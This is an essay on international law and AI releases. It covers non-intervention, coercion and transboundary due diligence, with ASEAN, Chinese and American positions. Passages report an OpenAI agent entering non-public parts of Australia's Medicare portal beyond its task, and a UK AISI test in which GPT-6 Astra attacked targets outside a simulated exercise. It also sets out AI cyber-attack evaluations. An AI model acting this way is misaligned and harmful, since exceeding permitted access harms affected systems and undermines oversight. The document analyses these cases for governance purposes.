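International law leaves some matters for each state to decide, and these make up its reserved domain. There is no fixed list of these matters. In 1923, France argued that its dispute with Britain over nationality decrees in Tunis and Morocco was a domestic matter, but the Permanent Court of International Justice found that it was not solely domestic.

Two years earlier, French decrees had imposed French nationality on people born in Tunis and the French zone of Morocco, both French protectorates, if one of their parents had also been born there. Some of these people were British subjects. Britain wanted to take the dispute to the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor. France replied that nationality was its own affair, and the League's founding treaty barred its Council from making recommendations on matters that international law left solely to one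 party. The Council asked the Permanent Court of International Justice whether this was such a matter.

Melbourne Law School's *Advisory Opinion No. 4 (Nationality Decrees issued in Tunis and Morocco)* summarises the answer. The judges accepted that nationality was in principle for each state to decide, but they called the scope of domestic jurisdiction "an essentially relative question" that depends on how international relations develop. Britain relied on treaties with Morocco from 1856 and Tunis from 1875, which France said had lapsed. The judges didn't settle who was right. Settling it would have required applying international law, and this alone meant that the dispute was not solely domestic.

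On this view, two countries could make the same decision about a model with different degrees of legal freedom. If A has accepted no relevant obligations, it is about as free as it can be to permit the release. If A and B are both parties to the Council of Europe's AI convention and it is in force, a disagreement over whether A has managed the model's risks concerns A's treaty obligations, even if A has complied with them. If A were in the European Union, it would have given up more of this freedom, because the Commission can restrict a model there.

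The International Court of Justice made a similar point about consent in its 1986 judgment. It saw nothing to stop a state from binding itself by agreement, even on a question as domestic as whether to hold free elections. But it found no such obligation in the assurances that Nicaragua's new leaders had given to the Organization of American States in 1979, which it regarded as a political pledge. It added that even a binding promise to the organisation would have been for the organisation to monitor, and would not have entitled the United States to enforce it militarily. If B has only a summit declaration to rely on, A's political promises may embarrass A but don't reduce its reserved domain.

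### The argument from sovereignty

A's minister might put the case against any discussion of the release like this:

1. Whether to permit the release is a domestic matter.
2. Discussing another state's domestic matter is interference.
3. A forum must not interfere in domestic matters.
4. Therefore, a forum must not discuss the release.

The argument works only if "domestic" and "interference" each keep the same meaning throughout. A decision can be "domestic" because people inside a country take it or because international law leaves the country free to take it. "Interference" can mean unwelcome comment or unlawful coercion.

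#### Is the release a domestic matter?

A has better support here than its critics may expect. The United States had justified its policy towards Nicaragua partly on the grounds that Nicaragua was building too large an army. The International Court of Justice replied that international law limits a state's armaments only through rules that state has accepted. If a government can expand its army without its neighbours' permission, it's hard to see why it would need their permission to leave a software company unrestricted.

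Harm in B would not by itself give B control over A's decision, just as a large country's interest rates affect foreigners without putting its central bank under foreign control. Effects abroad matter legally when A owes B a duty concerning them, such as due diligence, the duty to take reasonable measures against significant harm to other states. If that duty covers the release, A must act to reduce the danger but may choose how.

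Leaving companies alone is itself a policy that a state may adopt, so B gains little by arguing that A has decided nothing because a private company is publishing the weights. But the company's private status does help B in one way, because the non-intervention rule protects states. B can ask the developer to wait, or refuse to buy its products, without intervening in A's affairs, unless B is using the developer to coerce A.

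So A is mostly right about this step of the argument, at least if it has no treaty obligations and due diligence doesn't apply.

#### Is discussion interference?

Legally, this is the weakest part of the argument. States have discussed each other's domestic policies at the UN since it began. In 1946, India complained to the General Assembly about South Africa's treatment of people of Indian origin. South Africa cited Article 2(7), but the Assembly debated the complaint anyway, passed a resolution, and went on to condemn apartheid for decades. In 1962 it recommended that members stop trading with South Africa. In 1977 the Security Council used Chapter VII to impose a mandatory arms embargo. UN members thus distinguished between criticising a government, which the Assembly could do by itself, and enforcing measures against it.

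Other bodies routinely discuss domestic policy. International Monetary Fund staff visit most member countries every year and publish views on their budgets and banks. The UN's Human Rights Council reviews the human rights record of every UN member in turn. The United States took part in earlier reviews but stayed away from its own in November 2025, which shows how much such procedures depend on cooperation. In Moscow in 1991, the states of the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe, including the Soviet Union, agreed that human rights commitments were of "direct and legitimate concern" to all of them.

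Legal commentary supports the same distinction. *Prohibition of intervention*, from CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Estonia, concludes that merely influencing a state through persuasion or propaganda is not coercion.

A could cite a 1981 UN General Assembly declaration, which lists a duty to abstain from defamatory campaigns and hostile propaganda meant to interfere in another state's affairs. But 22 states, mostly Western, voted against it, and a rule needs wider acceptance than that to become customary international law. In any case, an accurate test report isn't defamatory.

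Another objection concerns B's motives. Wu, in a note in the *Harvard International Law Journal*, argues that "paternalistic interference", which is supposedly for the target's own good and uses no force, can still do harm and deserves stricter legal scrutiny. One reason is that a state can claim to be helping another while serving its own interests. B may have developers of its own who would welcome a delay to a rival's model. A would be right to ask about this, and B should disclose any such interest. But suspicion of B's motives is a better reason for someone else to repeat the test than for everyone to keep quiet about the result.

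#### Must forums stay out of domestic matters?

What non-interference forbids depends on the forum. Article 2(7) of the UN Charter restricts the UN, and ASEAN has its own non-interference clause, but the G7 and the AI summits have no founding treaty and therefore no such clause. Their members are still bound by the rule in customary international law, which forbids coercion but not criticism. States can also consent to scrutiny of their domestic policies, as they do when they join the International Monetary Fund.

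None of this refutes a narrower version of A's argument, that a forum must not coerce A over a release that no international obligation restricts. Most people who want forums to discuss releases could accept that, though they might disagree about which kinds of pressure count as coercion.

### The dispute over coercion

The judges who called coercion the essence of intervention never defined it. *On Coercion in International Law* (2019) finds that later courts and scholars hadn't either. Denmark also acknowledges, in its official position on the Cyber Policy Portal, that neither treaties nor custom define the term.

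The narrowest reading limits coercion to acts that almost every state considers coercive: force, threats of force and support for armed rebels. This rule is clear but nearly redundant, because other rules already forbid most of these acts. It would also fail to cover an operation that secretly altered another country's election results, which many governments now regard as a clear case of intervention.

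On a wider reading, non-interference forbids demands backed by threats. In June 2017, Saudi Arabia and several allies cut trade and transport links with Qatar, then presented thirteen demands, including the closure of the broadcaster Al Jazeera. A state may normally choose its trading partners, and it may ask a neighbour to close a television station, but on this reading it may not cut off trade to force the closure. Blackmail is similar. A journalist may publish an embarrassing story about a politician, and may ask the politician for a loan, but may not offer to drop the story in return for the loan.

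But ordinary diplomacy is full of demands and threats. Governments commonly refuse to cut tariffs until the other side cuts its own. People who favour the wider reading therefore need some threshold of severity, and states have never agreed on one.

Some coercion involves no demand. If hackers change an election result, they take a decision away from the victim state, perhaps without its knowledge. Defining coercion as depriving a state of control over its own choices would cover such cases.

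Governments tend to take the view of economic pressure that suits their position. Almost every year since 1992, the UN General Assembly has called for an end to the American embargo on Cuba, most recently in October 2025 by 165 votes to 7. Western governments have generally denied that economic sanctions are unlawful intervention. Yet in 2023, after China had blocked Lithuanian goods in a dispute over Taiwan, the EU adopted a regulation against economic coercion. It allows the EU to retaliate against countries that use trade or investment measures to change a sovereign choice by the EU or one of its members.

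One reasonable way to reconcile these positions is to say that the non-intervention rule doesn't forbid pressure to make a state keep an obligation, because the state isn't free to decide whether to keep it. Trade law or some other rule might still forbid the pressure. The weakness of this approach is that the state applying the pressure usually judges for itself whether the other has an obligation. The harder B presses A, the more it needs a persuasive account of A's legal obligations, though it needs no such account to publish a report.

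### Seven responses to the release

In May, B could respond in many ways, from publishing its institute's finding to attacking the developer's computers. The table assumes that A and B have no treaty on frontier AI and that A has broken no other obligation to B. Whether a response is lawful is a separate question from why B might choose it over another and how well it would work.

| Act by B or by a forum | Legal position | Main reason |
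|---|---|---|
| Publishing the finding | Lawful | It gives people information and threatens nobody |
| Recommending delay | Lawful | A and the developer remain free to refuse |
| Naming A | Lawful, though unfriendly | Criticism is not coercion |
| Denying market access | Usually lawful; contested if B uses it to demand a change in A's law | B may regulate its own market, subject to trade agreements |
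| Cutting supplies | Contested | The 1986 judgment favours B, but states disagree about economic pressure |
| Demanding inspection | Lawful as a request, contested with a serious threat, unlawful if officials enter without consent | A controls access to its territory |
| Disabling the system | Unlawful in almost all circumstances | It overrides A's choice and probably violates its sovereignty |

If B's institute promised confidentiality when the developer gave it access, publication could break a contract or B's own law, but that would be a separate complaint from intervention. A friendly relationship between the countries would not make naming A unlawful either. Nicaragua argued in 1986 that its treaty of friendship with the United States ruled out unfriendly acts in general. The International Court of Justice rejected that reading as too broad and distinguished unfriendly acts from acts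 that would defeat the treaty's purpose.

Purpose starts to matter when B restricts market access. If B forbids companies on its territory to use the model, it is making a choice about its own infrastructure. But if B shuts out all of A's software until A passes a licensing law, it is using its market to influence a decision that belongs to A. Many governments would still call this lawful, while others would call it coercion.

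Suppose instead that B makes a component that A's data centres need. B's best precedent for stopping exports is the International Court of Justice's observation that a state needn't keep trading with another for longer than it sees fit, unless a treaty or another legal obligation requires it. But most states belong to the World Trade Organization, whose rules restrict export bans, so B would probably have to rely on the exception for essential security interests. Even if lawyers agreed that B could stop exports, A would presumably call it coercion in every forum the two countries share.

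B may ask to inspect the model, and A or the developer may agree. But B may not enter A's territory without permission, even to gather evidence of a real danger. In October 1946, mines in Albanian waters damaged two British warships and killed more than forty sailors. The next month, the Royal Navy swept those waters without Albania's consent to collect mines as evidence. In 1949 the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for the explosions but also held that the minesweeping had violated Albanian sovereignty. The judges feared that a right to intervene for such purposes would be "reserved for the most powerful States", as the Court recalled in 1986.

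If B's agents hacked the developer's servers to run their own tests, the law would be less settled. Many governments believe such an intrusion violates sovereignty, while the British government denies that sovereignty is a separate rule that a cyber operation can break. Most states also spy in peacetime, and few want a treaty about it.

If B deleted the weights in a cyberattack before 1 June, the act would be easier to classify, because it would deprive A of control over a policy choice. An attack that caused serious physical damage could also amount to a use of force. B couldn't claim self-defence, because that requires an armed attack and publishing a file isn't one. It might plead necessity, which can excuse an otherwise unlawful act if nothing else would protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. Hungary tried this defence after abandoning a joint dam project on the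 Danube. In 1997 the International Court of Justice rejected it, partly because the environmental dangers Hungary feared were too uncertain. A plea based on a disputed finding that no second institute has checked would probably fail too.

The position would change if A had broken an obligation to B. An injured state may take countermeasures, which are proportionate and normally unlawful acts meant to make the other state comply. They can't include force. In Nicaragua's case, the International Court of Justice held that the wrongs the United States alleged could have justified countermeasures only by the countries that had suffered them, not by the United States as a third party. If the vulnerable software ran only in B, other members of a forum might therefore have less freedom than B to take countermeasures.

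### ASEAN's rule and its AI safety network

This legal freedom is of little use to B if A and its allies refuse to attend a meeting where B plans to speak. Governments enforce the political norm of non-interference mainly by objecting, blocking a text or staying away, none of which requires a court to decide whether they were right.

ASEAN has the best-known version of the non-interference norm. The principles in its Charter include non-interference in members' internal affairs and each member's right to be free from external "interference, subversion and coercion". The Charter is a treaty, so for its members the norm is also a legal commitment. But the same article also includes closer consultation on matters that seriously affect ASEAN's common interest, and a model that could disable several members' electricity networks would seem to qualify.

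ASEAN members apply non-interference more flexibly than the principle suggests. After Myanmar's army seized power in 2021, ASEAN leaders agreed on five points that included an end to violence and talks between the parties. When little progress followed from the army, ASEAN kept the army's commander out of that October's summit and invited a non-political representative instead, even though a coup is clearly an internal matter. ASEAN took this step only after months of killing, and the general remained in power.

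ASEAN leaders adopted a declaration on an AI safety network, ASEAN AI Safe, in Kuala Lumpur on 26 October 2025. CADE's *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management* (2025) describes the network as voluntary, non-binding and respectful of national sovereignty. Its role is to share knowledge, coordinate research, help members develop safeguards and support ASEAN's existing groups of digital officials. The governments acknowledged that the risks of AI include cross-border harms, fraud, misinformation and uneven technical capacity.

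Malaysia proposed the network and will host its secretariat, according to The Star's *Asean AI safety network secretariat to be based in KL* (2026). The network was still being set up in July 2026, when ASEAN's secretary-general said it would be formally established within the year (*SG Remarks for WAIC High Level Dialogue on Global AI Governance*, ASEAN, 2026).

If A and B were both members, B's institute could probably present its method for testing whether retraining removes a model's safeguards. It could offer to train other members' testers and perhaps show results from a model it didn't name, though everyone present might guess which one it was. B's officials could then approach A's informally, as ASEAN diplomats prefer to do with most disagreements. They would find it much harder to get A's name, or a request to delay the release, into anything the network published. For countries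 with few testers of their own, the training might be more useful than a public quarrel, but B has only until 1 June to act.

### China's principles

China has treated sovereignty as a principle of AI governance since at least October 2023, when it published its Global AI Governance Initiative. The initiative opposes the use of AI to interfere in other countries' internal affairs, exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' AI development, and unilateral coercive measures that disrupt the supply chain. Chinese officials evidently count American chip controls among these measures. China would therefore regard cutting supplies, one of the actions on the graded list, as plainly wrong.

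But the initiative also asks those who provide AI products and services to other countries to respect those countries' sovereignty and obey their laws, which could help B. B could argue that A's developer provides a product in B by publishing weights that anyone there can download. A would say that putting files on a server at home provides nothing to B in particular. Whichever is right, a Chinese-style appeal to sovereignty supports B's authority over what enters its market as well as A's authority over what its laboratories release.

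China does not treat international rules in themselves as an intrusion. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said in September 2026 that the UN should have a central role in AI governance, and that the dialogue with Washington should rest on respect, fairness and reciprocity (Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*). In Shanghai in July, Xi called for shared governance rules and technical standards (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). A government can support common rules and still resist scrutiny of its own decisions, particularly if it expects to help write the rules.

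In a forum that followed these principles, B could propose a general standard for testing open weights, preferably at the UN. A private question about A's release might also be acceptable, since Chinese officials have reportedly asked Washington similar questions in private. A public text that singled out A would probably not be acceptable.

### The American position

President Trump objects to outside control of AI. On 19 November 2026 he told leaders at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) forum in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, or anything that would control or stifle it, adding, "We won't allow that to happen, frankly" (News, *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China*, 2026). Trump was restating settled policy in blunter words. The year before, the White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios,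 had told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to assert central control over AI.

In the same speech, Trump said that AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that needed careful management (Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026)). He didn't say that governments should stop talking about them. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* contrasts his remarks with Xi's call on the same day for the United States and China to coordinate against AI risks. The two leaders differ on regulation, but less on whether to discuss the risks. China's foreign ministry recorded Trump as calling for cooperation on "super intelligence", according to EconoTimes, and his treasury secretary had spoken nine days earlier of exchanging methods for testing models before release.

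The statement also has limited legal weight because Trump expressed a policy and did not claim that international law forbids other countries from commenting on American models. The International Court of Justice drew this distinction in 1986, when it treated American officials' ideological reasons for intervening abroad as "statements of international policy" and not as claims about the law.

If A took the American view, B could probably share test results and warn A's officials about a specific attack, especially if terrorists or criminals might use it. Recommending a delay would be more delicate. B might do best to present the recommendation as advice to the developer, because A would quickly see a request from the forum as the start of regulation. A would almost certainly refuse a joint standard that required a second test before publication, however the other members worded it.

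These positions restrain governments less when they discuss other countries' AI, as Washington and Beijing have both done in their talks. A government that does this has little basis for insisting that B may never mention A's release, though it may still insist. B can answer that objection without denying A's sovereignty. The water and electricity networks in the institute's finding are on B's territory, and B has as much right to protect them as A has to decide how to regulate its developers.

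## Harm across borders as a ground for outside concern

When one state invokes sovereignty to defend its decisions about AI deployment, another can cite the principle that a state must not let activities under its control cause significant harm in other states. The duty is usually one of due diligence, so harm alone doesn't prove a breach. Courts developed the principle in disputes about smoke, naval mines and river water, and lawyers disagree about whether it extends to AI.

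### From smelter fumes to greenhouse gases

In the 1920s and 1930s, sulphur dioxide from a privately owned smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, drifted across the border and damaged farms and forests in Washington state. Canada and the United States went to arbitration, and in 1941 the tribunal ruled that no state may allow its territory to be used in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another, if the evidence is "clear and convincing". It held Canada responsible for the smelter's conduct and limited the emissions, but let the smelter keep operating. Lawyers cite Trail Smelter as the origin of the no-harm principle, though the case is weaker as a precedent because Canada had already agreed to pay for earlier damage.

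The International Court of Justice gave the principle a broader basis in its 1949 Corfu Channel judgment, which concerned British warships that struck mines in Albanian waters. The court never established who had laid the mines. It concluded that nobody could have laid them without Albania's knowledge, and that Albania should therefore have warned approaching ships. It held that a state may not "allow knowingly its territory to be used" for acts that violate other states' rights. The judges let Britain rely on indirect evidence of what Albania knew, since a victim can't normally investigate on another state's territory. B would have the same difficulty in proving what A's officials knew.

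In the Pulp Mills case, Argentina sued Uruguay over two mills planned for the river between them. The International Court of Justice found in 2010 that Uruguay had broken a 1975 treaty by authorising the mills before it notified their joint river commission. But Argentina failed to prove that the one mill in operation had unlawfully polluted the river, so the Court let it run. The Court also held that general international law now requires an environmental impact assessment when a planned industrial activity may cause significant harm across a border, but it left the contents of the assessment to each country's own law.

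The Court's advisory opinion of July 2025 applied the duty to climate change. Greenhouse gases come from every country and mix in the atmosphere, unlike the pollution at Trail, which came from one smelter and harmed one valley. The Court still held that each state must use due diligence to prevent significant harm to the climate, whether or not it has joined the climate treaties. A state can break this duty by failing to regulate private companies' emissions. The opinion isn't binding, but it is the fullest recent statement of what the judges think the duty involves.

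### The 2001 articles on prevention

The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, turned the principle into a procedure in its 2001 articles on preventing transboundary harm from hazardous activities. The articles cover lawful activities that risk causing significant harm abroad. "Significant" means more than detectable but not necessarily serious, and "risk" includes a low probability of disaster. The state where the activity takes place, called the state of origin, must then go through four steps:

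1. **Prior authorisation.** Nobody may begin the activity, or make a major change to it, without the state's permission.
2. **Risk assessment.** The state must base its decision on an assessment of the possible harm to people, property and the environment in other countries.
3. **Notification.** If the assessment shows a risk, the state must send the available technical information to the countries likely to suffer the harm. It must then wait up to six months for their answer before authorising the activity.
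4. **Consultation.** At either side's request, the states must look for preventive measures that both can accept, weighing the likely harm against the activity's benefits and the cost of prevention.

The Commission gave the affected state no veto, so if consultation fails, the state of origin may go ahead, provided it takes the affected state's interests into account.

B could copy its letter to A almost word for word from Article 11, which covers a state that expected a notification and did not get one. That state may send the state of origin a documented explanation of its concerns. If the state of origin sees no risk, it must give documented reasons, and if those don't satisfy the other state, the two must consult. During the consultations, the affected state may ask for feasible steps to reduce the risk and, where appropriate, for a suspension of the activity for a reasonable period.

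The articles never became a treaty, so they bind A only where they restate customary law. After Pulp Mills, risk assessment probably counts as customary law, at least for industrial activities, but the six-month wait probably doesn't. Prior authorisation would be awkward for A, whose law has no such step, and for the United States, where the June 2026 order disclaims one.

### OpenAI's agent in an Australian government portal

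An incident on 18 June 2026 shows how the principle might apply to AI. While working on a research task from OpenAI about public spending on medicines, an OpenAI agent gained access to non-public parts of the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The company has found no evidence that the agent reached anyone's medical records. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports that the model was experimental, not intended for public release, and running without the full safeguards of OpenAI's products. A rule that applied only at public release would therefore not have covered the incident.

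OpenAI discovered the access on 11 August, while reviewing its agents' past activity after the Hugging Face break-in, and notified the Australian government on 10 September. Stone (2026), in *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup*, counts 84 days between the access and the notice. OpenAI emailed the notice to a public tip-off inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal.

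Australia caused some of the later delay. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament, reports that the agency's staff first saw the email almost 36 hours after it arrived. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learned of the incident nine days after the email.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the incident public in New York during the UN General Assembly, on the same day that AI developers addressed the Security Council about safeguards (White, *Global AI cybersecurity concerns face new twist following Australia Medicare portal breach*). He telephoned or met OpenAI's Sam Altman that day to express "extreme concern" and his disappointment at the delay, according to Common Dreams' *Australian Officials Investigating OpenAI's Hacking of Country's Universal Healthcare System Portal* (2026). OpenAI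 apologised publicly on 28 September in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, repeated the apology at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. He said the company had waited because it wanted more of the facts first (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*), but had since learned that it was "better to inform, even with partial information" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026)). KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that, the week before the hearing, the company had told New South Wales about another intrusion within 48 hours. So OpenAI could evidently have given notice much faster in the summer, at least once it knew.

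On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review. Albanese announced mandatory reporting and a new AI safety regulator that can impose penalties, and the government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027. The recommendations are more tentative than the announcement. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) quotes one that the government "consider" mandatory reporting. Another is that officials explore a "failure to prevent" offence for companies that don't take reasonable steps to stop their models doing harm. That offence would impose a domestic version of due diligence on the developer instead of the state.

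### Does the duty cover AI?

The 2001 articles are limited to harm through "physical consequences", mainly to exclude the effects of economic policy. Under the Commission's commentary, a stockpile of weapons comes within the articles because it might explode, but not because somebody might use the weapons in a war. This example is awkward for B, because the risk from model weights comes from how people use them. B answers that the limit belongs to the articles and not to customary law, since the Corfu Channel judgment referred to other states' rights in general. The harm B fears, a failure of its water and electricity supply, is also physical, even if the attack that causes it is digital. The answer is less persuasive for the Australian incident, which caused no reported damage to equipment and which Albanese called minor as a matter of personal privacy.

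Another difficulty is that the developer is a private company. The Lowy Institute's *Hostile acts without intent* notes that nobody suggests Washington ordered the Australian intrusion, and that OpenAI apparently didn't order it either. International law doesn't normally treat a company's act as its government's, but due diligence concerns the government's own failure to regulate or supervise. The Trail smelter was private, and so are most of the companies whose emissions the climate opinion discusses.

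Australia would still have to show what the United States knew before 18 June and what it should have done. That would be hard for the June incident but easier if a similar one happened again. The Straits Times' *Australia warns of ‘unprecedented’ AI threat* reports that in October the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, listed the "unintended actions of AI agents and model testing" among new threats. No government that hosts a leading developer can now plausibly claim to have been unaware of the problem.

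With open weights, the harm may also depend on a criminal or a foreign army that neither A nor the developer controls. The best reply to this objection is a much older arbitration. In 1862 a private British shipyard was building a warship, the *Alabama*, for the Confederacy. American diplomats gave the British government evidence of the ship's purpose, but officials hesitated until it had sailed. It destroyed dozens of Union merchant ships. In 1872 arbitrators in Geneva held that Britain had failed to use due diligence and awarded the United States $15.5 million in gold for the damage done by the *Alabama* and other ships.

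The *Alabama* case closely resembles the test case, since a private builder supplied the means, a third party did the damage, and the threatened state had warned the government in time for it to act. But the *Alabama* had one customer and one obvious use, and Britain had agreed in advance to the rules that the arbitrators applied. Most people who download a frontier model will do nothing harmful with it, so the duty can't plausibly cover every misuse of a general-purpose tool. It more plausibly covers a specific danger that someone has documented and reported, such as the one in B's finding.

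The estimate of risk is disputed. Uncertainty is a good reason for a government not to ban a release, but a poor reason not to examine the evidence, because assessments are meant to reduce it. This reply gives B only limited help, though. In Pulp Mills, the Court refused to make Uruguay prove that its mill was safe, and countries may decide for themselves what an assessment contains. A could therefore commission a thin one. AI testers have no agreed method for showing this, since the institutes' network still hasn't settled whether a test needs an account of how harm would occur.

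States disagree most directly about due diligence in cyberspace. In 2015 a UN group of government experts, including Americans, Russians and Chinese, agreed on a voluntary norm that states should not knowingly allow others to use their territory for wrongful cyber acts. France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan are among the governments that consider due diligence binding online. The United Kingdom and Israel have said that state practice doesn't yet establish such a rule. Australia has published a cautious position, under which a state that knows of a wrongful act coming from its territory and can end it "should" take reasonable steps to do so.

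One reply is that cyberspace needs no special rule, because the general duty never depended on the technology. If a state must act against smoke and mines that endanger its neighbours, sceptics ought to explain why software is exempt. This is a good argument, but customary law depends on what states accept, and the United States, where most of the leading developers are based, has never clearly endorsed the duty online.

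B therefore has a respectable legal case but couldn't count on winning. The case is strongest for a specific and serious danger that the state of origin already knows about, and much weaker for the general worry that a powerful model might be misused somewhere.

### What Australia could ask for

Australia could ask OpenAI for a full account of what the agent did, with enough of the underlying records to check it. Stone argues that AI companies hold almost all the evidence about such incidents, which gives them great power over the response. Australia could also ask OpenAI to pay for the investigation, although the officials Stone asked could not tell him what it had cost. It could also require prompt notice of future incidents to a named office, and access for independent evaluators. OpenAI and Anthropic have said they would welcome a reporting law and acknowledged that notice is currently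 at their discretion, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. Australia can write such duties into its own law and enforce them against companies that do business there, without settling any question of international law.

From the United States, Australia could reasonably request three things:

- an investigation of the incident, with the results shared
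- an explanation of how American authorities will prevent a repetition
- a rule that developers tell the government promptly when their systems enter foreign networks, so that it can warn the country concerned.

The 2001 articles support the last request, since they require a state to notify others of an emergency "without delay". Granting it would give Australia some of what the planned US–China channel is meant to give China. But American officials couldn't have passed on a warning in June, because OpenAI didn't discover the access until August.

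To get compensation from Washington, Australia would have to prove that the United States had failed in a duty whose existence online is disputed. The loss seems to have been mostly staff time, and the Australian government has little reason to bring the claim because it wants American investment and protection.

### Haze in Southeast Asia

Southeast Asian governments faced the same conflict of principles over smoke. Fires set to clear land in Indonesia, often for palm oil and pulpwood plantations, regularly cover Singapore and parts of Malaysia in haze. After a disastrous season in 1997, ASEAN members signed a binding agreement on transboundary haze in 2002. It affirms each state's sovereign right to exploit its own resources and, in the same article, its responsibility to prevent damage to other states. Members must monitor fires, work to prevent them, and respond promptly when an affected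 neighbour asks for information or consultation.

The ASEAN haze agreement reflects its members' reluctance to interfere in each other's affairs. It has no penalties, members settle disputes by negotiation, and foreign firefighters may enter only with the host's consent. Indonesia, the main source of the smoke, did not ratify it until 2014, and the 2015 haze was among the worst on record. The agreement has been disappointing as pollution control, but it shows that governments strongly committed to non-interference can accept a neighbour's land clearing as a proper subject for a regional forum once the smoke crosses the border.

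Singapore lost patience and passed its own Transboundary Haze Pollution Act in 2014. The Act applies to companies, not Indonesia's government. A company whose conduct abroad contributes to haze in Singapore can be fined S$100,000 a day, up to S$2 million, and victims can sue. Because investigators can't easily work on Indonesian land, the Act lets courts presume a company's responsibility from maps, satellite images and wind data. In 2015 Singapore sent notices to several Indonesian companies, and Indonesian officials objected to the law's reach. Singapore prosecuted nobody under the Act for at least most of its first decade, partly because it still needed evidence from Indonesia.

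B could pass a similar law making foreign developers liable for damage that their published weights cause in B. It would mainly affect developers with assets or customers there. The source of the damage would be harder to prove than with smoke, because a satellite can trace a plume back to a plantation, but the victim of a cyberattack may never learn which model the attacker used.

### What A owes B

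Suppose B sends A its institute's finding on 2 May, with a written explanation. A then knows about the alleged danger. If the no-harm principle covers the release, A's first duty is to have competent people examine the finding before 1 June, preferably by repeating the test. A should then give B the result and its reasons, and consult B if they still disagree. The developer's trade secrets would justify withholding some details from B, but not refusing to examine the finding.

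If the finding holds up, A must take reasonable measures. It could ask the developer to postpone publication while B's operators repair their software. It could also help B find the flaws. A might reply that its law gives it no power to stop a release. Britain made a similar argument about the *Alabama*, and the arbitrators rejected it, holding that a government can't excuse a lack of diligence by saying that its own laws are inadequate. After publication, A would still have to tell B promptly whatever it learned about attacks.

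A has no duty to B to ban the release or to give B a right to approve it. If a careful check supports the developer, A may let the release go ahead, and A wouldn't automatically be liable if the check later proved wrong.

Timing weakens B's position. The International Court of Justice held in 2007, in Bosnia's genocide case against Serbia, that a state breaches a duty to prevent an event only if the event occurs. In May, B could therefore complain that A had refused to assess or consult, but not yet that A had failed to prevent an attack. B could take even that first complaint to the Court only if both states had accepted the Court's jurisdiction, whereas it could raise the complaint in a forum without such consent. B should first ask A to have the finding checked, because that request rests on the best-established part of the law and leaves the decision with A.

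## Voluntary influence through tests, reporting and company pledges

B's first request, to have its finding checked, needs the developer's agreement because the developer holds the model. A forum that can't give orders also relies on agreement, and it can influence a release by producing something that the people in charge of the release want or find hard to ignore. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers the model's tests and safeguards, describes an internal Safety Advisory Group that makes a recommendation to the company's leaders, who then decide. Test results, public promises, company reports and technical standards can all reach such people, though some take years.

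### Foreign tests of American models

Developers were slow to provide the early access to their models that they had agreed to around the Bletchley summit. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* cites a Politico report that, by late April 2024, three of the four companies involved had not yet given Britain's AI Security Institute this access. Later that year, the institute and its American counterpart jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before deployment. The arrangements remain voluntary, so a company that dislikes one result can offer less access next time.

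In spring 2026 Anthropic gave the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) early access to Claude Mythos Preview. AISI had run the same kinds of hacking test since 2023, so it could compare Mythos fairly with earlier models, according to Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment*. Mythos was the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. But nobody was defending the simulated network, so AISI couldn't say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-protected one. Mythos also failed to finish a simulation involving industrial control systems, although it got stuck in the ordinary IT part.

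The institute advised organisations to install security updates, control access and keep good logs, but made no recommendation about the release. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April and offered it only to selected organisations. The institute published its results afterwards. The restriction may not have resulted from the British tests, because Anthropic had its own evidence of the model's abilities. The institute does not claim in its account that it influenced the terms.

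The case of GPT-5.5 makes a direct link seem even less likely. On 30 April UK AISI published results in which OpenAI's model averaged 71.4% on the hardest set of hacking tasks, against 68.6% for Mythos (Digital Today). GPT-5.5 was also the second model to complete one of the institute's simulated attacks from start to finish, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Although the institute found similar abilities in both models, their developers chose very different terms of release, with OpenAI making GPT-5.5 available to the public. OpenAI could reasonably answer that the public product has safeguards that a test of raw ability may leave out, but OpenAI alone judged those safeguards good enough.

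OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, published on release day, included findings from a new UK AISI test. The testers wanted to see whether Astra would attack targets outside a simulated hacking exercise when earlier attempts had failed and someone seemed to have left the internet connected by accident. It did so in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Other language models simulated every system Astra touched, so it harmed nobody. Astra often considered that the setting might be fake, and the institute doesn't yet know how much this explains the model's behaviour.

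OpenAI at first limited Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. Two days before the launch, *Path to Astra* explained this limit using OpenAI's own evaluations and didn't mention UK AISI. OpenAI's leaders also used a longer internal report, which may have given UK AISI's results some weight. No public document shows that those results changed the terms of the release.

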